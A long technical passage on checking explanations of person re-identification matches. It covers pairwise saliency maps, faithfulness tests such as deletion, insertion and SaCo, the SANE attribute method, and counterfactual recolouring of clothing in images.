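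*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related technique that works better here, activation patching, which takes the component along w from one input and inserts it into another. If a third image shows a blue jacket and has the value −0.10, putting that value into the gallery embedding raises the squared distance to 0.50 − 0.0004 + (0.30 + 0.10)² ≈ 0.66. How much this increase of 0.16 matters depends on how close the next candidates are. It also depends on whether w is the direction in which the embedding would move if the jacket were blue, and the only way to check that is to change the jacket in the picture.

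## Can heat maps confirm an attribute explanation?

It takes a lot of work to change one garment in a picture without altering anything else. A saliency map, which is a heat map of the image regions that matter for a model's output, looks like an easier check. If the map for the office pair highlighted both jackets, it would seem to confirm the explanation "both wear a red jacket".

### From one image to two

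Researchers developed saliency maps for classifiers, which take one image and give each class a score. A re-ID model has no class for a person it never saw in training, and its match score depends on two images. The same jacket can raise the score with one gallery image and lower it with another. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) explains that single-input methods fall short because a similarity score multiplies two embeddings together, so the score has to be attributed to pairs of features, one from each input.

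Whoever makes the map must also choose what it should explain. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (2024) separates verification from identification. In verification, the maps should show which regions of two given faces the model treats as similar. In identification, each of the top gallery images needs its own map. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, instead compare a probe with another image of the same person and an image of someone else. Their maps show which regions bring the probe closer to the right person than to the wrong one. They chose this design because maps for pairs of faces nearly always highlight the eyes and nose, whoever the people are.

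### The exact case: average pooling

In the simplest re-ID models, the score splits exactly into contributions from image locations. Let the final feature grid have N cells, holding the lists a₁ … a_N for the query and b₁ … b_N for the gallery image. Average pooling gives q = (1/N) Σ aᵢ and g = (1/N) Σ bⱼ. Multiplying out the dot product gives

q · g = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ · bⱼ

Dividing by the lengths of q and g turns this into the cosine similarity. On an 8 by 4 grid, the score is a sum over 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs of locations. *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) adds up the pairs for each location to get one heat map per image. *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning* (Zhu, Yang and Chen, 2019) also keeps the individual pairs, so a user can pick a point in one image and see what it matched in the other.

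A toy model with two cells and two features, redness and paleness, shows how this works. In both images, one cell contains a red jacket, with features (2, 0), and the other contains a pale wall, with features (0, 1).

| aᵢ · bⱼ | Gallery jacket | Gallery wall |
|---|---|---|
| Query jacket | 4 | 0 |
| Query wall | 0 | 1 |

The cosine similarity is 1, with 0.8 coming from the jackets and 0.2 from the walls. If the gallery person wore a pale jacket in front of a red wall, the similarity would still be 1, but 0.8 of it would come from pairing the query's jacket with the gallery's wall.

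Zhu and colleagues found a real case of this kind on Market-1501. They ranked the gallery by similarity to one small region of a query, a pair of red shoes. The sixth result showed a person with no visible shoes, and the map of pairs linked the query's shoes to a red purse.

Even this exact sum has two limits. First, it starts from the final grid, and in a ResNet-50 each cell of that grid can depend on most of the crop, so a bright cell over the jacket may partly reflect the wall beside it. Second, a cell's contribution differs from the effect of removing that cell. In the toy model, setting the query's jacket cell to zero lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.45. The drop is 0.55 rather than the cell's contribution of 0.8, because removing the cell also shortens the query's embedding.

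### Pooling and attention in real models

Many models apply further layers after pooling. If these layers are linear, the score is still a sum, but it gains terms that involve the layers' constant offsets and belong to no pair of locations. Zhu and colleagues compared maps with and without one of these terms on photographs of birds. The maps without it located the bird correctly in 50.6% of images, and the maps with it in 44.9%. The test therefore favoured the maps that account for less of the score. Locating the bird measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the model may really use something else in the photograph, such as a branch.

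Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each feature, and both 2019 methods credit that value to the cell it came from. The contributions still add up, but if another cell has nearly the same value, covering the credited cell changes almost nothing.

Generalised-mean pooling, which Ye and colleagues use in their own baseline, lies between the two:

f = ((1/N) Σ aᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, f is the average of the cell values, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. If p = 3 and two cells both have the value 2, then f = 2. Removing one cell lowers f by 0.41, to 1.59, while removing both lowers it by 2. For non-linear steps, Zhu and colleagues suggest a straight-line approximation based on the gradient. Here it assigns each cell a contribution of 1, which adds up to the correct total but is more than twice the effect of removing either cell alone. The approximation is meant for small changes,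 so it can be inaccurate for a change as large as blanking out a jacket.

Heat maps are more problematic for vision transformers, whose attention layers repeatedly mix information between patches, with weights that depend on the image. The embedding is also often a summary vector instead of an average over patches. A common workaround, attention rollout, multiplies the attention weights of all layers together. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, tested it on a model that estimates a person's pulse from video and sets many links between patches to zero. Rollout gave all of those links non-zero weights, which made up about 48% of its total weight between different patches. Some of this may be legitimate, since information can travel from one patch to another through a third. Rollout's faithfulness score was no worse than that of the raw attention weights.

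### Gradients and masks

Methods that don't need an exact sum either use the model's gradients or cover parts of the image. Grad-CAM, the best-known gradient method, weights each feature by its average gradient across the grid. Zhu and colleagues show that applying Grad-CAM to cosine similarity shifts weight away from the strongest features and scatters the heat map. Using gradients of the plain dot product instead raised Grad-CAM's accuracy at locating birds from 16.7% to 48.3%.

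Integrated Jacobians is the gradient method closest to the sum over pairs. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) gives its formula for two inputs s and t:

f(s, t) ≈ Σᵢⱼₖ (s − rₛ)ᵢ Jˢᵢₖ Jᵗₖⱼ (t − rₜ)ⱼ

The r terms are uninformative reference inputs, such as blank images, and each J describes how the embedding responds to input changes between the reference and the real image. The method works through attention layers and assigns contributions to pairs of input features. In one text example from the 2025 survey, the contributions added up to a similarity of 0.618 with an error of 0.001. As with AMD, an accurate total doesn't show that the similarity is divided correctly among the pairs, and a different reference would divide it differently.

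Masking needs no access to the model's internals. RISE, a method for classifiers, covers random parts of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class score. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, Meijer and Bos (2025) tried weighting the masks by distance, but the distances typically differed by less than 0.0001 between masks, so the weights were nearly equal. They instead rank 1,000 masked images by distance and subtract the masks in the lowest tenth from those in the highest tenth.

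The amount of the image that is masked can change which part a heat map highlights. When Meijer and Bos compared a photograph of a car with the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels if the masks left at most a tenth of the image visible, but the body of the car if they left between 20% and 90% visible. Each map shows how the model responds to a particular amount of masking, and an operator would see only one map.

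Masking is also slow. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace, a masking method for faces, runs the model 2,260 times per map. Maps for the top 50 results of one search would take 113,000 runs.

### Doppelgänger Saliency

RichardWebster, Hu and colleagues (2022) applied masking to re-ID in *Doppelgänger Saliency* to help operators notice that two similar-looking people are different. They used MARS, a video dataset of 1,261 pedestrians filmed by six cameras. For each of 616 people, they hand-picked one track (a run of video frames) showing the person from the front and one representative frame from it. They then linked the 616 frames in a loop that kept neighbours as similar as possible, so each person appeared in exactly two look-alike pairs.

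They tested three re-ID models trained on Market-1501, with the weights frozen. For each pair, they extracted features from every frame of both tracks and trained a support vector machine (SVM) classifier to predict whether a frame showed person A or person B. They wanted it to overfit slightly so it would rely on what distinguishes these two people. Then they covered parts of each representative frame and recorded how the SVM's probability changed.

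The maps often highlighted logos, handbags, shoes and differences in clothing colour. They rarely highlighted faces, which RichardWebster and colleagues attribute to low resolution or to the models' reliance on clothing colour.

To measure faithfulness, they used the two standard tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion greys out an image from the most to the least highlighted pixels and averages the model's confidence along the way, so a lower score is better. Insertion starts from a grey image and restores the most highlighted pixels first, so a higher score is better. As a control, they retrained each SVM with the A and B labels shuffled and used the resulting maps to order the pixels when testing the properly trained SVM.

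| Model | Rank-1 on Market-1501 (%) | Insertion | Insertion, control | Deletion | Deletion, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 92.64 | 0.532 | 0.501 | 0.468 | 0.499 |
| DenseNet-121 | 90.17 | 0.547 | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.501 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.84 | 0.538 | 0.498 | 0.458 | 0.497 |

The maps beat the control for every model by a small margin, between 0.03 and 0.05, so they contain information about the SVM. The differences between models are even smaller, so they only weakly support the suggestion that the most accurate model may not be the most explainable.

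The more serious limitation is that these maps explain the SVM and not the match score. The SVM is trained to separate two particular tracks, while the match score adds up differences along every coordinate. Suppose the squared distance between two strangers is 0.10, with 0.01 from their shoes and 0.09 from their changing poses. The shoes stay the same throughout each track, so the SVM will rely on them and the map will highlight them, although they account for only a tenth of the squared distance. The map also doesn't show why the model placed the two strangers so close together, which depends on what they have in common.

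The control has the same limitation. Shuffling the labels changes the SVM but not the re-ID model, so passing this check is not evidence that the maps depend on how the re-ID model compares people.

The SVM can also use the background, because all the frames of a track come from one camera. RichardWebster and colleagues often saw substantial highlighting outside the person and suggest that a person detector could reduce it. But removing the background only from the map would hide a cue that the features still encode.

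The maps could still help an operator notice different shoes, which may prevent a false match, but RichardWebster and colleagues didn't test this with users. One could explain the match itself by covering parts of the query and recomputing the original distance with the same three models.

### Tests of faithfulness

Deletion also works on a match score, with some complications. A blank image still has an embedding, so its similarity to the gallery image may not be close to zero. Covering the same region in both images, as *Canonical Saliency Maps* (2021) does to make maps for face verification, may itself make them more similar because both then contain an identical patch.

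Meijer and Bos ran a deletion test on a photograph of a bee, comparing it with a photograph of a fly. Removing the parts that the heat map marked as least like the fly shortened the distance between the images considerably. Removing the parts it marked as most like the fly had no more effect than removing random parts. In this example, the map was informative about what separated the two images but not, by this test, about what they shared, which is what an explanation such as "both wear a red jacket" describes.

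Model randomisation is a more basic test of whether the map depends on the model at all. It shuffles the model's weights and makes the map again. Poolpol and colleagues cite earlier work in which some methods produced much the same map regardless of the weights. Meijer and Bos's method did well when they shuffled more and more layers starting from the output, as the correlation with the original map stayed between −0.27 and 0.28. But when they shuffled one layer at a time, the correlation stayed above 0.5 for half of the 16 layers and reached 0.92 for one. Either those layers matter little or the method is partly insensitive to them. A method that passes the test is sensitive to the model, but its maps can still be wrong.

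Removal with retraining addresses the objection that a model has never seen images with grey patches. The tester removes the highlighted regions from all the images, trains a new model on what is left and measures the loss of accuracy. Poolpol and colleagues describe a benchmark of this kind in which several methods did little better than choosing regions at random. For re-ID, the result would be hard to interpret because a new model that never sees jackets will learn to use trousers, and its accuracy may barely fall even if the original model relied on jackets.

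The SaCo coefficient sorts regions by highlighting into equal-sized groups and covers one group at a time, so the effects don't accumulate as they do in deletion. It then compares every pair of groups, where sᵢ is the average highlighting of the more highlighted group and sⱼ that of the other. A pair counts as +(sᵢ − sⱼ) if covering the more highlighted group changes the output more, and as −(sᵢ − sⱼ) if it changes the output less. The coefficient F is the sum of these values divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1.

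Chen and Nordling adapted SaCo to continuous outputs by replacing the drop in class confidence with the average absolute change in the predicted pulse signal. Re-ID could use the absolute change in the match score. Suppose a map gives the jacket 0.8, the trousers 0.4 and the wall 0.1, and covering each changes the score by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02. The jacket and trousers are in the wrong order, so F = (−0.4 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 1.4 ≈ 0.43. But an absolute change has no direction, so a region that makes two images less alike counts the same as one that makes them more alike.

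Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, write ten faithfulness measures in a common notation and note that they often conflict. They prove that a map would score best on all ten if it correctly ordered the effects of removing every possible set of regions. Such a map may not exist, however. Consider a model that recognises an outfit by either the jacket or the trousers:

| Removed | Drop in match score |
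|---|---|
| Trousers | 0.05 |
| Wall | 0.10 |
| Jacket and wall | 0.15 |
| Jacket and trousers | 0.60 |

The first two rows require the wall to be brighter than the trousers. The last two rows both include the jacket, so they require the trousers to be brighter than the wall, and no heat map can satisfy all four. People's clothes often contain this kind of redundancy.

### How the choice of mask changes the verdict

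Poolpol and colleagues compared seven saliency methods on 116 breast scans and covered regions of the scans in four ways. The table shows deletion scores for three of the methods and for a random order. Lower scores are better. Attention masking stops the transformer from using a patch but leaves its pixels unchanged.

| Covering | Random order | Grad-SAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
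|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.373 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.412 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the covering, but the two best methods swap places by differences within the margin of error. The result for black patches is firmer. Every method scores about the same as a random order, and all the scores are close to one third, the average expected from a three-class model that ignored the scan. Black patches apparently disrupt the model so much that their position hardly matters.

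By contrast, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, tested ten methods on ordinary photographs and found consistent trends with black pixels, blur and noise. Poolpol and colleagues used a black far darker than anything in their scans, which may partly explain the difference.

No single way of covering image regions seems to be safest for every model. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how far different coverings push an embedding away from those of normal images. Of the six coverings, heavy blur moved the embedding least for DINOv2 and most for a standard vision transformer. The order in which regions are covered also matters. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared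 two versions of a bird classifier, and which one looked better depended on whether they covered the most or the least highlighted regions first.

### Faces with a known answer

A stronger test uses images for which the region a heat map should highlight is known in advance. Williford and colleagues built one for face recognition, called the inpainting game. They used an image generator to repaint one of eight regions, such as the nose or eyebrows, in 561 images of 95 people. The original and repainted faces differ only in that region, so a network that tells them apart must be using it.

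Williford and colleagues tested saliency methods using faces and repainted versions of them. Most of the changes were too slight for a network to distinguish the repainted face from the original, so the test used only the image triplets where it could. For a ResNet-101, 543 of 3,648 triplets qualified. Each saliency method marked the regions of a probe that favoured the original face over the repainted one. The researchers then replaced the marked pixels with pixels from a repainted version of the probe and checked whether the network's answer changed.

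When methods were allowed to wrongly mark up to 5% of the pixels outside the repainted region, the best method changed the network's answer in 81.6% of cases and the worst in 45.4%. With a limit of 1%, these figures fell to 43.8% and 13.2%. For repainted eyebrows, the rate for one of the better methods fell from 94.2% to 6.5% because it couldn't separate the eyebrows from the eyes. So even good heat maps can be unreliable about small details, which in re-ID might be a logo or a bag strap.

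Zhu and colleagues tested heat maps against a different kind of known answer, an angle of rotation. They trained a model to match street photographs with aerial images, rotated the aerial images and tried to recover the angle from the maps. The estimated angle was within 3.5 degrees of the true one in just over 16% of cases when they used maps of image pairs, compared with under 12% when they used separate maps of the two images.

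The inpainting game could be adapted to re-ID by repainting a jacket or a bag, but the known answer would still be a region. In the face version, a repainted eyebrow may differ in shape, thickness and colour, and a method gets a full score for locating the eyebrow, regardless of which difference the network used.

### The jacket lights up

In the formula for average pooling, each term aᵢ · bⱼ is a sum over hundreds or thousands of features. The heat map shows only the total, not how much each attribute contributed. Suppose the jackets contribute 0.8 to the similarity in two different models. In one, 0.7 comes from their colour and 0.1 from a logo, and in the other it's the reverse. "Both wear a red jacket" is a reasonable explanation for the first model and a poor one for the second, but their heat maps are identical. If blanking out the jacket removes both cues, the models can also get identical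 results in deletion, insertion and SaCo.

Keeping the features separate doesn't solve the problem, because they have no names and too many of them matter. In a face network that Stylianou and colleagues examined, the ten most important of 512 features contributed less than 30% of the similarity between two images of the same person. Some methods, such as AMD and SANE, attach names to maps, but the names come from labelled data.

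Because heat maps struggle to show whether texture, shape or colour makes two images similar, Roberts and colleagues look for recurring directions in a model's embeddings, which they call concepts. Their method removes one concept at a time and records how the similarity changes. On photographs of tops, a linear formula predicted the similarity score well from the importance of 1,500 concepts (R² above 0.87).

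This is closer to an attribute explanation, but someone still has to name each concept by looking at the image crops that activate it most. If those crops all show red jackets with a white logo, the same ambiguity returns. Zhu and colleagues had this problem with the red shoes and the purse. Their map showed which two regions the model had paired, but they could only suggest that the reason might be the shared colour and an arm that looked like a leg.

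A faithful map can therefore more easily contradict an attribute explanation than confirm one. For the office pair, it would identify the model that relies on the scene by highlighting the walls. It might not distinguish the model that relies on colour from the one that relies on build, because a broad build shows in the outline of the jacket. In both cases, the operator would see two highlighted jackets above the words "both wear a red jacket".

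## Does changing the named attribute change the match?

The most direct way to check the explanation "both wear a red jacket" is to recolour one jacket, leave the rest of the picture unchanged, and compute the match again. Researchers call the edited picture a counterfactual. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) poses the general question of what minimal change to the input would change the model's prediction.

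Let s(q, g) be the similarity between the query and a gallery image, and let g′ be the gallery image with the jacket now blue. The effect of the edit is

Δ = s(q, g) − s(q, g′)

A positive Δ means that the red jacket was raising the score. Editing the gallery image changes only that image's score and shows whether it would still have ranked first if the person in it had worn blue. Editing the query changes its similarity to every gallery image, so the whole gallery has to be ranked again. The new ranking shows whom the system would have returned for a suspect in blue.

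### How SANE chooses an attribute

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, tested attribute explanations in roughly this way. Their method, Salient Attributes for Network Explanation (SANE), takes a fixed similarity model and a pair of images, a query and a reference. It returns a heat map and one attribute of the query, such as "golden" for a necklace that matches a ring. SANE combines three sources of information:

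- **A saliency map.** RISE masks the query 2,000 times while the reference stays as it is, which gives a map m of the query regions that matter for this pair's similarity.
- **An attribute predictor.** A ResNet-50 produces one activation map n for each attribute and averages it into a confidence â. The confidences add up to one, so the attributes compete with each other.
- **A global prior.** For each attribute, a linear classifier finds a direction in the similarity model's embedding, much as a probe does. The TCAV score is the share of examples on which a small step in that direction has a positive influence on the model's output. Each attribute gets one score for the whole model, whatever the pair.

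The attribute predictor is trained with the loss L = L_Huber + λL_match, where λ = 0.005. The Huber term compares the predictor's confidences with the attribute labels. The matching term uses saliency maps made with up to five similar references, and measures the distance from each saliency map to the closest activation map among the query's labelled attributes. Training therefore pulls the activation map of at least one true attribute towards the region that the similarity model responds to.

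This assumes that at least one labelled attribute explains each match. If the model matched two images using the wall behind the person, the same term would shift the map for some garment towards the wall.

SANE ranks the attributes by

e = φ₁ â + φ₂ cos(m, n) + φ₃ TCAV

with weights chosen on held-out data. Only the middle term depends on the reference image. The confidence depends on the query alone, and the prior on neither. Suppose all three weights are 1, "striped" has the values 0.30, 0.60 and 0.40, and "black" has 0.20, 0.40 and 0.80. SANE then names "black", by 1.40 to 1.30, although "striped" fits this particular pair better on both of the other terms.

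### The replacement test

Plummer and colleagues tested whether removing the named attribute changes the similarity score, using colours because they are easy to repaint. In one example, SANE attributed the score for a white dress and black leggings to those two colours. Recolouring the dress lowered the score in most cases, but raised it when the dress became black like the leggings.

Most attributes are harder to edit, so the researchers replaced the whole image instead. To delete "striped" from a query, they searched the test set for the images without that label that were most similar to the query in every other attribute. For fashion, the replacement also had to be the same type of item, such as a shoe for a shoe. Because a replacement can differ from the query in other ways too, they averaged the similarity to the reference image over five replacements. To insert an attribute that the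 query lacks, they searched for similar images that have it.

The test used 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. One contains fashion products, and its model scores how well two items go together. The other contains animals, and its model places animals of the same kind close together. The table shows the percentage change in similarity.

| How the attribute was chosen | Fashion, deleted | Fashion, inserted | Animals, deleted | Animals, inserted |
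|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −6.3 | 25.3 | −8.5 | 2.1 |
| By a plain attribute classifier | −8.1 | 25.9 | −2.8 | −0.8 |
| By the TCAV prior alone | −8.5 | 28.0 | −22.0 | 3.4 |
| By SANE without the prior | −10.9 | 27.1 | −10.7 | 6.0 |
| By SANE | −11.8 | 31.5 | −24.1 | 6.2 |

On both datasets, deleting SANE's attribute lowered the similarity more than deleting a random one. This test is better evidence than AMD has because it measures how the model's output responds rather than how well the explanation agrees with labels.

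The random row is the baseline for the others. Inserting a randomly chosen attribute into a fashion image raised the similarity by 25.3%, so at most 6.2 percentage points of SANE's 31.5% increase come from its choice of attribute. The rest comes from swapping one product for another.

The plain classifier selects the attribute with the highest confidence, which is roughly the one a person would notice. On animals, deleting that attribute changed the similarity less than deleting a random one, so it explained the match worse than a random attribute would.

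### A good explanation of the model, but not of the pair

On animals, the prior alone reached −22.0, close to the full method's −24.1. The prior alone beats random choice by 13.5 points, about 87% of the full method's 15.6-point advantage. But the prior uses one fixed ranking of attributes and picks the highest-ranked one that the query has, so it would give the same explanation if the reference were a different animal.

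So on this dataset, SANE's information about the particular pair adds only 2.1 points, and Plummer and colleagues report the figures without margins of error. On fashion data, SANE beats random choice by 5.5 points, of which the prior accounts for 2.2 and the information about the pair for the other 3.3.

The global ranking may well describe faithfully what the animal model responds to in general. But an operator who reads a reason under a match will assume it explains that match. If a re-ID model used jacket colour in most cases, a method that always named the jacket would score well on average over thousands of pairs, even though it would give the wrong reason for pairs the model had matched by the corridor in the background.

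Plummer and colleagues tested SANE only on fashion and animals. Their replacement test would need changing for re-ID, because replacing a person's image with someone else's also changes the identity, which is what a re-ID model is trained to detect. Suppose two images of a person in a red jacket have a similarity of 0.82. Replacing one of them with images of strangers lowers the average similarity to 0.52 if the strangers wear red jackets and to 0.45 if they wear blue. A test that used only the blue jackets would attribute the whole fall of 0.37 to the colour, although 0.30 of it comes from the change of person and only 0.07 from the colour.

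Pictures of the same person in another jacket would avoid this, but, as on PRCC, the camera usually changes too. *When Person Re-identification Meets Changing Clothes* (2020) used computer-rendered people who kept their clothes between cameras 2 and 3 and changed them between cameras 3 and 4. Neural networks' accuracy fell by roughly 30% to 50% when the clothes changed. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* reports that an ordinary baseline's Rank-1 accuracy fell from 94.1% to 67.3% on the same camera pairs. The software could have changed only the jacket by rendering each person again with the same camera and pose.

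### Repainting, regenerating and rendering

One way to recolour the jacket in a real photograph is to find its pixels with a segmentation model and change their hue, keeping the shading of the folds. Segmentation is good enough for this on clear images. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, compared automatic masks of animals with 400 hand-drawn ones and found a median overlap of 98.2%. A jacket in a blurred crop of 256 by 128 pixels will be harder to segment. Changing the hue also works poorly for black or white clothes, which have almost no hue to change.

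Generative editing instead redraws the picture from an instruction such as "make the jacket blue". The edges look more natural, but the rest of the picture can change too. *Improving and Inspecting Cross-View Consistency in Design-Print Virtual Try-On* (2026) compared the two approaches on a printed garment in five colours. The mask can leave the old colour around the edges of the print, but it changed the face less. On a scale where identical faces score 1, the similarity between faces in differently coloured versions was 0.94 with the mask, 0.91 with the generative edit and 0.82 with an older procedure. If a re-ID model uses the face, the effect of these changes on the match would be mistaken for an effect of the colour.

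Sun and Zheng (2018), in *Dissecting Person Re-identification from the Viewpoint of Viewpoint*, built PersonX, a set of 1,266 three-dimensional figures in a game engine that gives the user exact control over the light, the background, the camera and the direction each person faces. Models may treat rendered people differently from real ones, so Sun and Zheng compared three re-ID methods on PersonX, Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID, and the methods ranked in the same order on all three datasets. That is encouraging, but two of the methods were nearly tied, and a consistent ranking doesn't establish that a method uses the same cues on rendered and real images.

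### Recolouring Market-1501

The closest work to a recolouring test in re-ID is still *Learning Shape Representations for Clothing Variations in Person Re-Identification*, from 2020. It used a generative model to recolour the clothes in images from Market-1501, keeping the type of clothing the same, though its texture may change. The resulting dataset, Div-Market, has 24,732 images of 200 people. The paper also converted the original test images to greyscale, on one side of the comparison or on both. The paper's model, CASE-Net, learned to give the colour and greyscale versions of an image similar embeddings.

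| Rank-1 (%) | Original colours | Query grey | Gallery grey | Both grey | Div-Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCB | 93.2 | 13.6 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 15.7 |
| DG-Net | 94.4 | 15.1 | 37.7 | 52.9 | 19.7 |
| CASE-Net | 94.6 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 56.2 |

PCB's accuracy falls sharply when only the query is grey and partly recovers when the gallery is grey too. Much of the drop must come from the mismatch between query and gallery, because making the gallery grey should not have helped if grey images were just too unfamiliar to the model or carried too little information. But the whole image was turned grey, including the background, so the mismatch isn't only in the clothing.

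PCB's fall from 93.2% to 15.7% on Div-Market doesn't prove that it matches people by colour, because the gallery is also different, and different people in it can wear the same colours. CASE-Net's Rank-1 is also 38 points lower on Div-Market, although a model that ignored colour should hardly react to recolouring. Either CASE-Net still uses colour, or the harder gallery and the traces left by the generator cause a good part of its drop. If they do, they probably cause part of PCB's 78-point drop too. Running the generator on the same images with everyone's original colours would have measured how much of the drop comes from the generator.

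### Counterfactuals for faces and animals

There is more work of this kind on face matching than on re-ID. *Sim2Word* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses counterfactuals to find attribute words, such as "pointy nose", that explain the similarity of two faces. The method hides parts of the image, so it can attribute an effect to the wrong word. Roberts and colleagues note that hiding one concept may also hide another. *Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) also alters parts of the face that people have names for. *Understanding Deep Face Representation via Attribute Recovery* instead recovers facial attributes from the embedding and uses counterfactuals to explain individual cases, including wrong decisions.

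*Causality and "In-the-Wild" Video-Based Person Re-ID* discusses using counterfactual reasoning to make models more robust, with simulated interventions that teach them to disregard clothing or background. Nobody seems to have used counterfactual reasoning to check attribute explanations of a re-ID model.

*Who Remains, What Changes* (2026) reports a related result in which the text was edited rather than a picture. Its system searches for pedestrians using a picture and a written description of a change. When the text correctly called the target's shirt white, the similarity was 0.77 and the target ranked first. When the text called the shirt green, the similarity fell to 0.73 and the target ranked fourth. The paper suggests that the similarity fell so little because a green cast in the scene made the white shirt look greenish.

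### Did the edit itself cause the fall?

An edited photograph may contain blurred edges or odd textures that were absent from the model's training data. These, rather than the change in the jacket's colour, could cause a fall in similarity.

The control is to run the editor without changing anything. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026), which edits faces to find out what a deepfake detector responds to, includes this control. Encoding and rebuilding the image without an edit changed the detector's verdict in 0% of cases, so the verdict changes at other settings came from the guided edit. A match score is continuous, so rebuilding the image could shift it slightly, and the baseline should therefore be the rebuilt image rather than the original photograph.

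Removing something from a picture creates a related problem, because the blank area keeps the shape of what was removed. Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, point out that the hole left by cutting a jaguar out of a photograph can still reveal its pose and how the camera framed it. They filled the hole with generated scenery before measuring how well models could identify the animal from the background. For one model, the mAP from the background alone was 0.52 times the mAP from the animal alone. For another, the ratio was 1.17, meaning that it identified jaguars better from the background than from the animal.

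To make edited images familiar to an animal re-ID model, Upadhyay and colleagues trained four versions of it, replacing 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the training images with copies that had no background. They classed the model as driven by shortcuts on seven of 34 datasets at 0% and 25%, four at 50% and three at 75%. They conclude that unfamiliar images explain only part of the problem. Like the retraining tests of heat maps, this is only indirect evidence about the original model.

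Editing the embedding instead of the image avoids creating strange pictures. In Roberts and colleagues' tests, removing a concept from the embedding generally kept it closer to the embeddings of normal images than covering pixels did. But nobody can look at the edited embedding, and they acknowledge that it is unknown what change in pixels the edit would correspond to. An embedding edit labelled "jacket now blue" therefore still needs to be confirmed with an image in which the jacket has been recoloured.

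### Did the edit change something else?

Generative editors often make broad changes. Without a mask to confine its edits, Counter-DECEIVR flipped the detector's classification every time, but it changed so much of the image that the edits no longer showed what the detector had responded to. An unconfined edit of the office picture might turn the jacket blue, narrow the shoulders and make the light on the wall cooler.

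Pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside the jacket removes most of these changes. The tester should then measure whatever could still have moved:

- whether the edit worked: *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) had a vision-language model check each synthetic face against the description it was made from, and rejected those that didn't fit;
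- whether other attributes stayed the same: *AlignFace* (2026), a study of how similar people find edited faces, estimated lengths and shapes from facial landmarks and colours from histograms;
- whether the person is still recognisable: *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) compares face embeddings before and after the edit, and also records how often a face detector fails on the result.

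People can also check the edited picture. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) has raters judge whether the target attribute changed convincingly and whether everything irrelevant stayed the same. This is a proper use of human judgement because the raters assess the picture, not the faithfulness of the explanation.

The editor's output varies randomly, so a test needs several versions of each edit. *RePair* (2026), which edits wrongly retrieved images to make harder training examples, generates several candidates and keeps one. A faithfulness test can do the same, as long as the tester chooses the version before seeing any match scores. A tester who picks the version with the largest effect will find an effect for almost any attribute.

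### Can another cue hide the effect?

Δ can be small even when the model uses the attribute. If two cues each suffice for a match, removing either one changes little, so the test wrongly suggests that the model uses neither.

Upadhyay and colleagues compare retrieval of tiger images using the full image, the animal alone, and shortcuts alone, meaning the background or the animal's bare outline. They treat query and gallery images the same way each time.

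| Rank-1 of the MiewID model (%) | Full image | Animal only | Shortcut only | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tigers (ATRW) | 94.1 | 91.0 | 86.0 | 1.2 |
| Zebras (StripeSpotter) | 94.7 | 94.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

On zebras, matching depends entirely on the stripes. On tigers, removing the background lowers the score by 3 points and removing the coat pattern lowers it by 8, so neither seems to matter much on its own, but removing both would leave nothing to match. Upadhyay and colleagues call such datasets overdetermined. They also warn that high accuracy from a shortcut alone shows only that the shortcut contains information about identity, not that the model used it when given the full image.

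Changing the cues together as well as separately controls for redundancy. For the office pair, this means recolouring the jacket in front of the original wall and again in front of a new one. If recolouring the jacket affects the match much more with the new wall, the original wall was masking the model's dependence on the jacket.

### The office pair, tested

The numbers in this example are invented. The query and the gallery image from the two corridors have a similarity of 0.82, and the next-best candidate has 0.77. The tester edits only the gallery image.

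| Gallery image | Similarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 | 1 |
| Rebuilt by the editor, nothing changed | 0.81 | 1 |
| Jacket recoloured blue | 0.79 | 1 |
| Lighting changed by an equal amount | 0.78 | 1 |
| Wall replaced | 0.66 | 6 |
| Wall replaced and jacket recoloured blue | 0.64 | 7 |

Recolouring the jacket lowers the similarity by 0.03, but the image editor itself accounts for 0.01 of that, and a lighting change of the same size lowers the similarity by 0.04. The fall is therefore not specific to the jacket's colour, and it gives the explanation little support. The two images were already very similar, so almost any change to one of them would lower the similarity.

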